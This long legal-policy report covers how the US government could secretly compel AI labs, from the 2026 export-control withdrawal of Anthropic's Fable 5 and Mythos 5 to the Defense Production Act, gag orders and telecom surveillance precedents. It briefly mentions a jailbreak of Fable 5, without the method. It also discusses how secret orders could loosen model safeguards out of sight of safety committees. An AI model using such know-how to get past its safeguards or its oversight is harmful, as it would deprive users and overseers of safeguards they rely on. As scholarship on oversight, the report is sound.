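In June 2026 the US government used export controls, which restrict what companies may send abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The company had released Fable 5 publicly on 9 June. It had given Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred every foreign national from both models, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff.

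A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull its newest model. Since it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic announced the order that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no "specific details" of the security concern, and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, the letter did cite a general risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain or use the models. Anthropic had to work out which incident had prompted the order, and concluded that the government was reacting to a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards,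 which Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, known software flaws, and later reported that several less capable models could find the same ones. Brown, in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, suspected retaliation for the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denied any retaliation.

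The department had used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The government does not publish such letters, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Anthropic seems to have been free to disclose this one, so it was not secret legal process in the sense used here. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. Two days later, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) wrote to the department, still asking for the factual basis of its finding and a full list of the powers it had relied on.

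The order's legal basis is also doubtful. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal framework "facially plausible" and noted that this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Under the rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. But a user who types a prompt receives only an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers.

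Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found it a "considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the technology. The government could reply that foreign labs can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting large numbers of its answers. The essay counters that people can, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat sharing that program with a foreigner in the US as an export. The company Legion Legaltech raised similar objections in a lawsuit on 23 June.

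Negotiations ended the restrictions within three weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June the department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to approved organizations. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

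In the letter lifting the controls, the Commerce Secretary also wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. The article also reported that OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 merely because the government asked.

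The directive did not mention Anthropic's classifiers, but the company changed them while trying to restore access to its models. The change made a safeguard stricter, but an agency could use the same pressure to weaken one, perhaps without ever issuing an order to change the model that anyone could challenge or disclose. Customers might not notice a quiet agreement about a filter as they would a sudden shutdown.

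### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and has to renew its main powers periodically. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense and require companies to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act to force the removal of the company's safeguards. The Pentagon did not carry out the threat, so no court had to decide whether the Act allows the government to force such a change.

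The government could argue that access to a model is a service, that national defense requires it, and that the power to allocate services includes deciding what form they take. A lab could answer that the Act lets the government get an existing product ahead of other customers but not redesign it. Commerce Department rules give this answer some support, because they let a supplier reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. A lab might claim that its use restrictions are among those terms.

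The government could reply that those rules cover priority orders, and that the president's power to allocate services is separate and broader. It could also rewrite the rules. The Act has no general gag clause like those in surveillance law, but the government could keep much of the arrangement secret by classifying the contract.

### Compelled speech

A lab could also object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them. Apple raised this argument in 2016. The free-speech group FIRE (2026) and four other organizations developed it for AI in a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. They argue that a model's values and refusals reflect its developers' choices, much as a newspaper's contents reflect its editors'. On that view, ordering a lab to remove a refusal would be like ordering a newspaper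 to print an article.

The brief relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that treated social media companies' choices about what to show users as expression. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that First Amendment protection might be weaker where a company leaves such choices to an AI system. A lab can point to the written principles it trained the model on, but it does not choose or review each answer.

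In its reply to Apple, the Justice Department argued that the order concerned what the software did, not any message it expressed, and that nobody outside Apple would see the code. The department could argue the same about a model that only one agency uses, since the public would never mistake the model's answers for the lab's opinions. A court that accepted this argument would probably apply a more lenient test.

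Even if a court counts a refusal as speech, the government could win by showing that the order was narrowly tailored to a compelling need. FIRE's brief cites a 2010 terrorism case, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, to show that national security does not excuse the government from a demanding test, though the government won that case. Anthropic obtained an injunction in March 2026, but according to EFF, one of the groups behind the brief, the judge relied on the government's retaliation for the company's public criticism. A secret order to remove a refusal would raise a different question if there had been no public dispute beforehand.

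### Four hypothetical orders

How these arguments would apply to a lab depends on what an order requires it to do. The table covers only public law, and the FISA Court may have decided some of these points in opinions that remain classified.

| Order to the lab | Settled | Arguable | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs longer | The government can have a named user's existing records preserved | Keeping all users' future chats | A secret order to do so for intelligence purposes |
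| Flag one user's chats live | With the right court order, the government can intercept one account | Making the lab build new software for this | Making a model judge which chats matter |
| Switch off a refusal for one customer | Nothing specific | Using the All Writs Act or the Defense Production Act where a less restricted version exists | Any order of this kind |
| Train a special model | Nothing specific | Using the Defense Production Act where the lab already sells custom models | Any order of this kind |

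**Keeping logs longer.** The Stored Communications Act lets the government require a provider to preserve existing records while it seeks a court order, but the Justice Department's guidance is not to use this power for records that don't exist yet. A court can order a company to keep future records. In May 2025, during The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected to the burden and the harm to privacy, but had to keep saving new conversations until September.

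That order shows that a court can override a deletion promise, even for users with no part in the case. But it was public and rested on a litigant's duty to preserve evidence, so it doesn't show that an intelligence agency could obtain a similar one. A compelled-speech argument would probably not help a lab fight a retention order, since storing a chat expresses nothing. Outsiders would also struggle to recognize a secret order from its effects. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5 to study jailbreaks, and a lab that lengthened retention because of a secret order might appear to be doing much the same.

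**Flagging chats live.** Federal wiretap law requires providers to give the technical help needed to intercept a target's communications with minimal interference to the service. FISA has similar provisions, including for Section 702 directives. A lab that already copies chats into a monitoring system would find it hard to argue that complying is too burdensome. A lab that had to build a new system could argue that the duty to assist doesn't require it to redesign its product, and that Congress exempted information services from the 1994 law requiring networks to be tappable.

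Courts have accepted some limits on the help companies must give investigators. In 2003, a federal appeals court ruled that the FBI could not make a company turn its in-car communication system into a listening device, because doing so disabled the service for the driver. In 2018, Reuters reported that a judge had refused to hold Facebook in contempt after the company declined to help wiretap voice calls on its Messenger app. The ruling remained sealed even after civil liberties groups and The Washington Post sued to see it, so other companies can't rely on its reasoning.

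The government could answer that a lab's classifiers already sort chats by subject, so adding a rule for one account would be a small change. The lab could object that a classifier would have to interpret the chats for the government and would sometimes be wrong. If the lab had to scan every user's chats to find the relevant few, it could also object under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches.

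**Switching off a refusal.** Suppose agents have lawfully seized a laptop and want a model to map its owner's contacts, but the model refuses. Surveillance law fits poorly because the refusal doesn't stop the agents from collecting anything. Under the All Writs Act, the government's best argument would be that compliance would place little burden on the lab. Labs already adjust safeguards for approved customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. A judge might compare that to the telephone company's existing use of pen registers.

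The lab could reply that it has no connection to the laptop or its owner, and so is further removed from the case than Apple was. If another model or ordinary software could do the job, the lab could also argue that the agents don't need its help. Its compelled-speech argument would be stronger here than against an order for logs or monitoring, especially if it had trained the refusal into the model on principle. The government would answer that only its own agents would see the output.

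**Training a special model** is the heaviest of the four demands. Apple objected to a few weeks' work for ten people, while a lab might need many more staff, costly computing time and months of testing. The lab could also argue that the order would force it to invent a product that contradicts its published principles, which is close to the compelled speech FIRE's brief describes. The government could offer to pay, and could point out that Anthropic has already built Claude Gov, a version of its model for national security customers. But Anthropic chose to build that version and set restrictions on its use.

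A court would also find such an order hard to enforce. Compliance with an order for an encryption key is easy to check, because the key either decrypts the traffic or does not, and the FBI could tell at once that Levison's tiny printout was useless. But if a lab delivered a special model that still refused some requests, a judge would have to decide whether its engineers had disobeyed or had tried and failed to remove the refusals through training.

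## How gag orders work and who inside a company may know

A company can carry out a secret order only if some of its staff know about it. How many may know, and how long they must keep quiet, depends on whether the gag comes from an FBI official, a judge or the secrecy rules for FISA orders.

### Three kinds of gag

A national security letter comes with a gag order if a senior FBI official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's life, or interfere with an investigation or diplomacy. The U.S. Code then bars the company and its officers, employees and agents from revealing that the FBI asked for records.

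The gag on a national security letter has no fixed end date. Under the FBI's *Termination Procedures for National Security Letter Nondisclosure Requirement*, which date from November 2015, agents review the gag three years after the investigation begins and again when the investigation closes. The FBI lifts the gag unless it finds that one of the listed harms is still a risk. The procedures schedule no reviews after the investigation closes, so a gag left in place at that point can continue indefinitely.

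A company can challenge the gag in court or notify the government that it wants a review. Under the U.S. Code's *Judicial review of requests for information*, the government then has 30 days to ask a judge to continue the gag, which stays in force during the case. The government can show its evidence to the judge alone. A judge who finds reason to believe that disclosure may cause one of the harms must continue the gag. Anyone who knowingly breaks the gag to obstruct an investigation or court case can go to prison for up to five years. Once a judge has ordered the gag, breaking it can also be contempt of court.

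Prosecutors who use the Stored Communications Act must ask a judge for the gag at the start. *Delayed notice*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the judge to find reason to believe that disclosure "will" lead to flight, lost evidence, intimidated witnesses or similar harm. A gag on a national security letter requires only that disclosure "may" cause harm. The judge can set any duration. Justice Department policy normally limits these Stored Communications Act gags to a year, but the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2019) noted that it allows longer or even indefinite ones in "extraordinary circumstances". A company can ask the court to lift or change the gag, and the court can punish a breach as contempt.

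Recipients of FISA orders and Section 702 directives must keep the surveillance secret, and the government also classifies the details. According to the federal appeals ruling *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (9th Cir. 2023), classification usually lasts ten years, but officials can extend it to 25. A company can challenge its duty of secrecy in the FISA Court and then appeal to the Court of Review. Willfully disclosing classified information about communications surveillance is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

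### Why the government wants silence

A suspect who learns of a warrant can delete files, flee or warn accomplices. In the ChatGPT case, agents did not yet know who ran the dark web sites, so if OpenAI had told the account holder about the warrant, that person could have wiped the servers and disappeared. That damage would have been permanent, whereas a company under a temporary gag can still tell its customer a year later.

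Intelligence agencies also worry about what other people could learn from a disclosure. In the Twitter case, a senior FBI official, Jay Tabb, argued that disclosing even the total number of orders would give terrorists "a roadmap" to surveillance on the platform. A rise in the total could show that investigators had become interested in the platform, and a breakdown by type could show whether they were reading messages or only collecting records. A report of zero orders could suggest that the platform was safe to use. Tabb expected other companies to follow if Twitter published such figures, which would let adversaries compare platforms. For example, a foreign intelligence service that wanted a chatbot to translate stolen documents could choose the one lab that had reported no orders.

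The main objection to gag orders is that they are prior restraints, meaning that the government forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. US courts are especially suspicious of such bans. Gag orders also silence people who know first-hand how the government uses its powers. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a national security letter in 2004 and could not publicly identify himself as the recipient until 2010. During those years, Congress debated and amended the law on these letters.

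The government replies that a company knows about a letter only because the government sent it, so the gag doesn't stop the company from saying anything it could have said before. Courts disagree about this argument. The Second Circuit's *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey* (2008), which was Merrill's case, rejected it because the company had not chosen to take part in the investigation. The Ninth Circuit's *Merrick Garland v. Under Seal* (2022) endorsed an earlier finding that these gags resemble confidentiality rules that courts have upheld. Even the Second Circuit thought a reasonable likelihood of harm to a terrorism or espionage investigation would "virtually always" outweigh a company's interest in disclosing one letter.

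### What the litigation changed

Before the 2008 ruling, a company had little chance of defeating the gag on a national security letter, and perhaps three recipients had ever tried. If a senior official certified a danger to national security or diplomatic relations, the judge had to accept this unless the official had acted in bad faith. The Second Circuit struck down that rule. It also held that the government had to start the court proceedings, and suggested that companies need only give notice that they object. Congress put a similar notice procedure into law in 2015.

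In April 2016, Microsoft sued the Justice Department over the gags that judges issue. It had counted 2,576 of these orders in 18 months, of which 1,752 had no end date. In February 2017, a judge allowed its free-speech claim to go ahead. That October, the department told prosecutors to justify each gag individually and, barring exceptional circumstances, to ask for no more than a year. Microsoft then dropped the suit, so the case produced no final ruling on whether indefinite gags are constitutional. The one-year limit is only a department policy, which a later administration could withdraw.

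In July 2017, the Ninth Circuit upheld the amended law on national security letters in *In re National Security Letter*. The challengers were CREDO, a mobile phone company, and Cloudflare, which helps run and protect websites. CREDO had received a letter in 2011, but EFF, which represented both companies, could not name them as its clients in these cases until days before the March 2017 hearing. The court applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. It found that the law met this standard, partly because the FBI must consider each recipient individually and a company can always ask for a review.

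Another provider received three letters in 2011 but did not ask for a review until 2018, when it wanted the court to schedule future reviews itself. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2022 that this was unnecessary, because the provider could get another review at any time with a brief request. The gags were still in force after 11 years. A company that handles thousands of demands has little incentive to keep asking about old ones, so the burden of requesting reviews may matter more than the court assumed.

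The Twitter case extended these restrictions from individual letters to totals. In April 2014, Twitter asked to publish how many national security demands it had received in the second half of 2013, in more detail than the reporting bands allow. The Ninth Circuit ruled against it in March 2023, relying mainly on classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers could not see. EFF called the ruling "a new low in judicial deference". Outsiders can't assess the evidence that persuaded the judges, though totals from nine years earlier seem much less sensitive than details of a live investigation.

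A company that challenges a gag order may still have to hand over the data on time. The D.C. Circuit (2023) upheld an order that stopped Twitter from telling Donald Trump about a search warrant for his account. It also upheld a $350,000 penalty against Twitter for producing the data late while it contested the gag. The Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal in October 2024 and gave no reasons, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court denies X appeal challenging constitutionality of nondisclosure order* (2024).

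Companies had more success in the D.C. Circuit's *In re: Sealed Case* (2025). A magistrate judge had let prosecutors attach a gag to any subpoena they issued in one investigation over the next year if they decided that disclosure would cause harm. X, formerly Twitter, objected when it received one of these subpoenas. The appeals court ruled that the judge must make that decision. It did not rule out every advance order of this kind, and it did not decide X's free-speech argument.

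Outsiders may never learn whether judges follow the ruling. In February 2026, the same court refused to unseal most of the government's applications for gags in a grand jury investigation of a Senate lawyer, Jason Foster, even though the investigation had long been closed and Google had told Foster about the subpoena. The court's reasons included protecting the reputations of people whom prosecutors investigate but never charge. Rosen and Sujeeth (2026), in *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox*, conclude that a company's best chance to contest secrecy is when it receives the order.

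Congress may tighten the rules for these gags. The U.S. Senate's *NDO Fairness Act of 2026* (2026) would limit most of them to 90 days at a time and require written findings from the judge. A company that challenged a gag could normally withhold the data until the court decided, which Twitter could not do in the Trump case. The House passed its version for the third time on 31 August, according to *RGS Applauds Third Passage of the NDO Fairness Act* (2026), a statement from the industry coalition Reform Government Surveillance. Neither earlier version became law. The bill would leave the gags on national security letters and FISA orders unchanged.

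In *Data Proxies for the Stored Communications Act*, Kris (2026) proposes letting customers appoint an independent third party to act for them when a gag order stops the provider from notifying them. The proxy could, for example, claim attorney-client privilege over a lawyer's files.

### Who may be told

The law does not list the jobs in an AI lab, so parts of this table are inferences from the general rules.

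| Person | National security letter | Judge's gag | FISA order or directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company lawyer | Yes, for legal advice | Usually, under the terms of the order | Yes, but access to classified material needs government approval |
| Engineer who carries out the order | Yes, if necessary | Yes | Yes, but normally with a clearance for classified details |
| Director, safety committee member or alignment researcher | Only if necessary to comply, or if the FBI agrees | Probably, unless the order forbids it | Only with a clearance and a need to know |
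| Investor | No, unless the FBI agrees | No, unless the court agrees | No |
| Foreign parent or subsidiary | Only if necessary to comply, or if the FBI agrees | Probably not, if it is a separate company | Almost never |

Under the U.S. Code, a company that receives a national security letter may tell the people it needs in order to comply, a lawyer who gives it legal advice, and anyone else the FBI permits. The first group would include an engineer who pulls account records but not a manager who is only curious. Everyone the company tells must obey the same gag, and the FBI can ask for their names, except those of the lawyers.

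The Stored Communications Act has no such list. It lets a judge order a provider not to notify "any other person", which read literally would include even the company's own lawyer. But these orders commonly allow legal advice, and X's lawyers have contested several. Since a company can act only through its staff, "other" probably means people outside the company, so directors could be told. The U.S. Senate's bill would add express exceptions for lawyers and for people needed to comply. That would make clear that lawyers can be told, but it might also imply that the company can't tell anyone else in the company.

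Access to classified information requires a clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a need to know that specific information. The government decides whether someone has that need. In the Twitter case, the company's outside lawyer, Lee Rubin, passed a background check after a judge told the government to start the clearance process. The FBI still refused to show Rubin its classified evidence, because it did not think helping a private company sue the government counted as a need to know. The appeals court held that Twitter had no constitutional right to have its lawyer see the evidence. The government could also refuse to show classified information to an AI lab's security chief who has a clearance.

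The government normally grants security clearances only to US citizens, which further limits what foreign staff and affiliates may know. A company with foreign owners that wants classified work must also agree to measures that keep those owners from accessing classified information. OpenAI's Irish company is responsible under European law for its European users' data, but these rules might prevent its American affiliate from telling it about a directive that covered those data.

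### Boards and safety committees

Directors oversee the whole company, but these rules do not entitle them to know about every order. A board might have to know about an order if the company needed its approval to start a lawsuit. The case for telling directors about a routine request for one user's account details is weaker, and few safety committees would want to review one.

Staff who don't know about an order could, however, discover a change to the safety stack. Suppose a Section 702 directive required a lab to exempt a target's account from automatic bans, so that the target kept using the service. An engineer could add the exemption without knowing the reason for it. An alignment researcher who later found it might report it as a fault, much as Yahoo's security team mistook the company's email scanner for the work of hackers. A colleague who knew about the directive could not explain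 the exemption, and the researcher might even remove it.

In some cases, the lab could report the change without giving the reason. The gag on a national security letter prohibits disclosing that the FBI sought or obtained records, so it would not obviously stop an engineer from describing a new logging setting. But a company served under FISA has to protect the secrecy of the surveillance itself, and describing the exemption could reveal that someone was under surveillance.

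OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee relies on briefings from the company's leaders. If a gag order barred those leaders from disclosing a change to the model, the committee could approve the release without knowing about the change. Its approval would therefore give the public no assurance that no secret order had changed the model's safeguards.

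A lab could try to avoid this by requiring the committee's consent to every change in the safety stack. It could then argue that it can't comply with an order without telling the committee. The government might reply that a company can't use its own rules to expand the group of people allowed to know about an order, or it might clear one member. That member could object to the change but couldn't tell uncleared colleagues why.

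### Investors and the securities exception

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026), so it must now report regularly to investors. US securities law has a national security exception, in 15 U.S.C. 78m(b)(3), but it covers only the duties to keep accurate books and records and to maintain adequate internal accounting controls.

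The exception applies when a company cooperates with a federal agency on a national security matter under a specific written directive. The agency's head must issue the directive under presidential authority and state the facts that justify it. It expires after a year unless the agency head renews it in writing. Each October, the agency head must send a summary of these directives to the House and Senate intelligence committees. In 2006, President George W. Bush delegated to the Director of National Intelligence the power to authorize them.

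A surveillance order alone does not trigger the exception. A listed lab, for example, would normally have to record the government's payments for Section 702 assistance accurately, but the right written directive would let it disguise or omit them without breaking the accounting rules.

The exception does not free a company from its duty to file reports or from the ban on misleading investors. A separate securities rule keeps classified information out of public filings. When a company leaves something out for this reason, the rule requires it to file a statement from an agency that the information is classified or that its classification is undecided. If that statement became public, it would alert investors that information had been left out.

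Most orders would not put a company in this position, because a request for one account is unlikely to affect its share price. The main antifraud rule also does not generally require companies to disclose everything important. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone does not violate the part of the rule that covers misleading statements, though a half-truth can. A lab could therefore face a claim that it had misled investors if it told them it *might* one day have to weaken its safeguards when it had already done so under an order. 15 U.S.C. 78m(b)(3) would not protect it from that claim.

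## How telephone and internet companies responded to classified demands

Since 2001, telephone and internet companies have obeyed some secret demands, questioned others, fought some in court and, in at least one reported case, refused outright. Most of the demands compared here were classified. The subpoenas for US senators' phone records were issued through the ordinary criminal process, but they came with gag orders, and the companies have since explained in writing how they handled the subpoenas.

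### AT&T after 2001

In October 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails, and to collect telephone and internet records in bulk, without orders from the FISA Court. The agency needed the telephone companies' help. According to a 2007 report by the Senate intelligence committee, the companies received letters stating that the president had authorized the activity. All but one of the letters added that the attorney general considered it lawful, and the remaining letter cited the White House counsel instead.

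AT&T helped the NSA with its surveillance. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, later described a locked room in one of the company's San Francisco buildings, where equipment received a copy of the internet traffic passing through. In documents that The New York Times and ProPublica published in 2015, the NSA praised the company's "extreme willingness to help".

AT&T would have faced no fine for refusing, since no court had ordered it to help, though it might have lost goodwill with a large customer. Helping carried the greater legal risk, because federal law lets customers sue a company that unlawfully intercepts or discloses their communications.

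The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005. The following month, EFF sued AT&T on behalf of its customers in *Hepting v. AT&T*, and Klein gave evidence. The government asked Judge Vaughn Walker to dismiss the case, arguing that it would expose state secrets. He refused in July 2006, reasoning that public statements by the government and AT&T had already revealed the general outline. Meanwhile, AT&T rewrote its privacy policy for internet and television customers. The new version described their account information as business records that AT&T owned and could disclose to "safeguard others".

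In July 2008, Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity. A judge had to dismiss a lawsuit if the attorney general certified that the company had helped in response to a letter like those the Senate committee described, or that it had not helped at all. The judge could check only whether substantial evidence supported the certification. If the attorney general declared that disclosure would harm national security, the judge's public ruling could not reveal which of the two grounds applied, so a customer could lose the case without learning whether AT&T had done what the lawsuit alleged.

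Walker dismissed *Hepting* and dozens of similar cases in 2009. The Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity in 2011. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal the next year, so no court decided whether AT&T had broken the law.

### Qwest's refusal

Qwest, which provided telephone service in 14 mostly western states, also received a request for its customers' call records in autumn 2001. Joseph Nacchio, then its chief executive, asked whether the government had a warrant or other legal authority, according to a statement by his lawyer. He refused the request when he learned that the government had none. USA Today reported the refusal in May 2006, citing people who said Qwest had worried about its legal liability.

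A jury convicted Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive, of insider trading in April 2007 for selling Qwest shares while knowing that the company would probably miss its financial targets. In court papers unsealed that October, he described an NSA request at a meeting in February 2001, months before the September 11 attacks, and said the agency withdrew a lucrative contract after Qwest declined. He argued that the prospect of secret government work had justified optimism about the shares. The trial judge considered this irrelevant to the charges.

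The papers are heavily redacted, and Nacchio had an obvious reason to make the claim. The prosecution had a basis unrelated to the NSA, since Qwest had corrected its accounts by more than $2 billion. It is more plausible that the agency gave a contract to a more cooperative company, but no public document proves it. It is also unclear what Qwest did after Nacchio left in 2002.

### Yahoo's challenge

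The Protect America Act of 2007, which preceded Section 702, let the government order companies to help with surveillance of people it reasonably believed were abroad. Yahoo received directives under the Act and told the government by letter that it did not intend to comply. The docket in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Directives to Yahoo Inc. Pursuant to Section 105B* (2014) shows that on 21 November 2007 the government asked the court to compel compliance.

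Yahoo argued that the directives violated its customers' rights under the Fourth Amendment. The government replied that Yahoo had no standing to raise other people's rights. But the customers could not sue over surveillance they did not know about. Yahoo's lawyers point out in ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014) that if the government had won on standing, nobody could have challenged such surveillance until prosecutors used its results in a criminal case.

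The court ruled against Yahoo on 25 April 2008. Yahoo's lawyers had to wait four days to read the order and could not take notes. They received a copy on 5 May, and the government demanded an answer the same day. Olsen, then a senior Justice Department lawyer, told the court that the government had allowed one more day, and that Yahoo then wrote that it would not start the surveillance until the court had ruled on its request for a delay (Olsen, 2014).

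On 9 May the government asked the court to fine Yahoo if it lost its request for a delay and still did not begin complying within 24 hours. The Justice Department's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2014) proposed at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. Yahoo would have owed $1.75 million after one week, about $26 million after four and roughly $7.2 billion after twelve. The NZ Herald compared the last figure to Yahoo's entire revenue for 2008. The judge denied the delay the same day the government filed its motion. Yahoo filed a report on its compliance on 14 May and never had to pay the fine.

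The Justice Department later defended the threat by noting that a court had already heard Yahoo's challenge and ruled against it. But Yahoo's appeal was still pending, and the surveillance had been running for months by the time the Court of Review decided the appeal.

That decision came on 22 August 2008. According to the *Statement by the U.S. Department of Justice*, the judges accepted that Yahoo could assert its customers' rights but rejected its main argument. They held that foreign intelligence is a "special need" that justifies an exception to the warrant requirement, and that the government's procedures for choosing targets and protecting Americans' information made the surveillance reasonable.

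Yahoo had to argue against those procedures without seeing all of them. Its lawyers first saw the government's classified appendix in August 2014. The appendix included a January 2008 decision in which the FISA Court had reviewed the procedures under a very lenient standard.

The Court of Review published a redacted opinion in January 2009 that omitted Yahoo's name. The government declassified the name in June 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks and a request from Yahoo, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*. Yahoo released more than 1,500 pages of the case papers in September 2014. The government had originally told Yahoo's lawyers to expect the case to stay secret for 25 years.

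Other companies learned of Yahoo's defeat long before the public knew that Yahoo had resisted. With the court's permission, the government showed them documents from the case to persuade them to comply, according to the ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*.

### The bulk telephone-records orders

In May 2006, the FISA Court began ordering telephone companies to hand over records of all their customers' calls every day. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The court renewed the orders about every 90 days. They relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain records relevant to a terrorism investigation.

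The companies obeyed these orders, and Judge Claire Eagan wrote in August 2013 that none had ever challenged one, although the law allowed it. Filing a challenge carried little risk beyond legal costs, since a company could keep supplying records while the court considered the case. The Washington Post reported in 2014 that Sprint had questioned the legal basis in 2009 and prepared a challenge, but dropped it after the government showed the company its classified reasoning.

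The Guardian published one of the orders, addressed to a Verizon subsidiary, in June 2013. USA Today had reported in 2006 that the NSA was collecting call records, but the public did not know that a court was ordering companies to hand them over. In December 2013, a federal judge in Washington found the programme probably unconstitutional. A company that press reports identified as Verizon cited this ruling in January 2014, when it became the first company to challenge an order. The FISA Court rejected the challenge in March and published its decision in April. The court kept renewing the programme, and one order ran until 5 December 2014, according to ODNI (2014).

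In May 2015, the Second Circuit ruled that Section 215 had never authorized the collection of telephone records. Civil liberties groups were able to bring the case only because the leaked order showed that a company they used was handing over their records. The telephone companies could have made the same argument at any time in the previous nine years. They might still have lost, because they would have had to start in the FISA Court, which had approved the programme dozens of times.

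### The senators' phone records

In 2023, Special Counsel Jack Smith was investigating Donald Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election. His office used grand jury subpoenas to obtain phone records, and judges issued gag orders barring the phone companies from disclosing them. Republican committee chairs Grassley, Johnson and Jordan count at least 43 subpoenas to Verizon and two to AT&T. Three of the Verizon subpoenas covered phone numbers linked to at least 11 senators.

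One of the three subpoenas, dated 25 May 2023, listed 12 phone numbers without names and asked for call records from 4 to 7 January 2021. Verizon checked that the subpoena was valid on its face and delivered records for all but one number on 6 June, a company executive told the Senate Judiciary Committee's chair (Fisher, 2025). The gag order lasted a year and barred Verizon from telling anyone outside the company except its lawyers.

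The same month, AT&T received a subpoena for the campaign accounts of two members of Congress. Its lawyers noticed whose accounts they were and asked Smith's office how it viewed the Speech or Debate Clause, which protects lawmakers' legislative work from investigation. The office did not reply or pursue the subpoena, so AT&T turned over no records. When the two companies' letters came out in October 2025, Fox News contrasted Verizon's compliance with "AT&T's resistance".

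Three weeks later, in November 2025, Bopp (2025) corrected AT&T's account in *Second Response to October 11, 2025 Letter to AT&T Services, Inc*. AT&T had handed over records for the personal phone of Kevin McCarthy, then Speaker of the House, in response to a January 2023 subpoena. By February 2026, AT&T had found another subpoena from the same month that it had also complied with. According to *Testimony of David R. McAtee II* (McAtee, 2026), both subpoenas gave only a phone number, and thousands of customers shared the names on the accounts.

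A company that disobeyed would have risked contempt and fines. McAtee, AT&T's general counsel, said that another company pursued by Smith's office had faced a fine that doubled each day. But AT&T only asked the prosecutors a question, which brought no penalty and did not violate the gag order.

Smith's public report mentioned the subpoenas in January 2025, but most of the senators learned that they were affected when the Judiciary Committee's chair, Charles Grassley, released an FBI document that October. Verizon's gag order had been due to expire more than a year before that release. Verizon told Grassley that it did not know whether the government had extended the order.

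In summer 2025, Verizon gave the Senate a list of past demands for official Senate lines but left out the May subpoena, which it attributed to human error. Senators have since asked why Verizon did not mention the subpoenas when Grassley requested such information in October 2023, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Colleagues Grill Verizon for Failing to Disclose Arctic Frost Subpoenas*. The gag on the May subpoena was still in force that month, which might explain that omission but not the one in 2025.

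Verizon strengthened its promises under pressure. In October 2025 it offered to notify senators of gagged demands for their personal lines once the gag expired. By February, Miller (2026) was promising in *Testimony of Chris Miller* that Verizon would challenge such gags in court. The promise covers members of Congress but does not mention ordinary customers. Verizon was also discussing something similar with the White House.

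Democrats on the committee defended the investigation and objected to questioning companies that had obeyed lawful subpoenas. In September 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn sued Smith over the records, according to *Jack Smith faces new lawsuit over congressional phone records* (Walker, 2026).

### Ten demands compared

The delays below run from the exact or approximate date of the demand to the first public account that identified the company or the orders. The rows on Lavabit, Yahoo's email scanner and Apple's British notice summarize disputes described earlier.

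| Demand | Company's choice | Cost of refusing | Result | How the public learned | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T: NSA programme, October 2001 | Helped | No fine, but perhaps lost goodwill | Immunity from lawsuits in 2008 | Press leak, then a lawsuit in January 2006 | 4.3 |
| Qwest: call records, autumn 2001 | Refused, according to its former chief executive | A lost contract, allegedly | No known handover before he left | Press leak, May 2006 | 4.6 |
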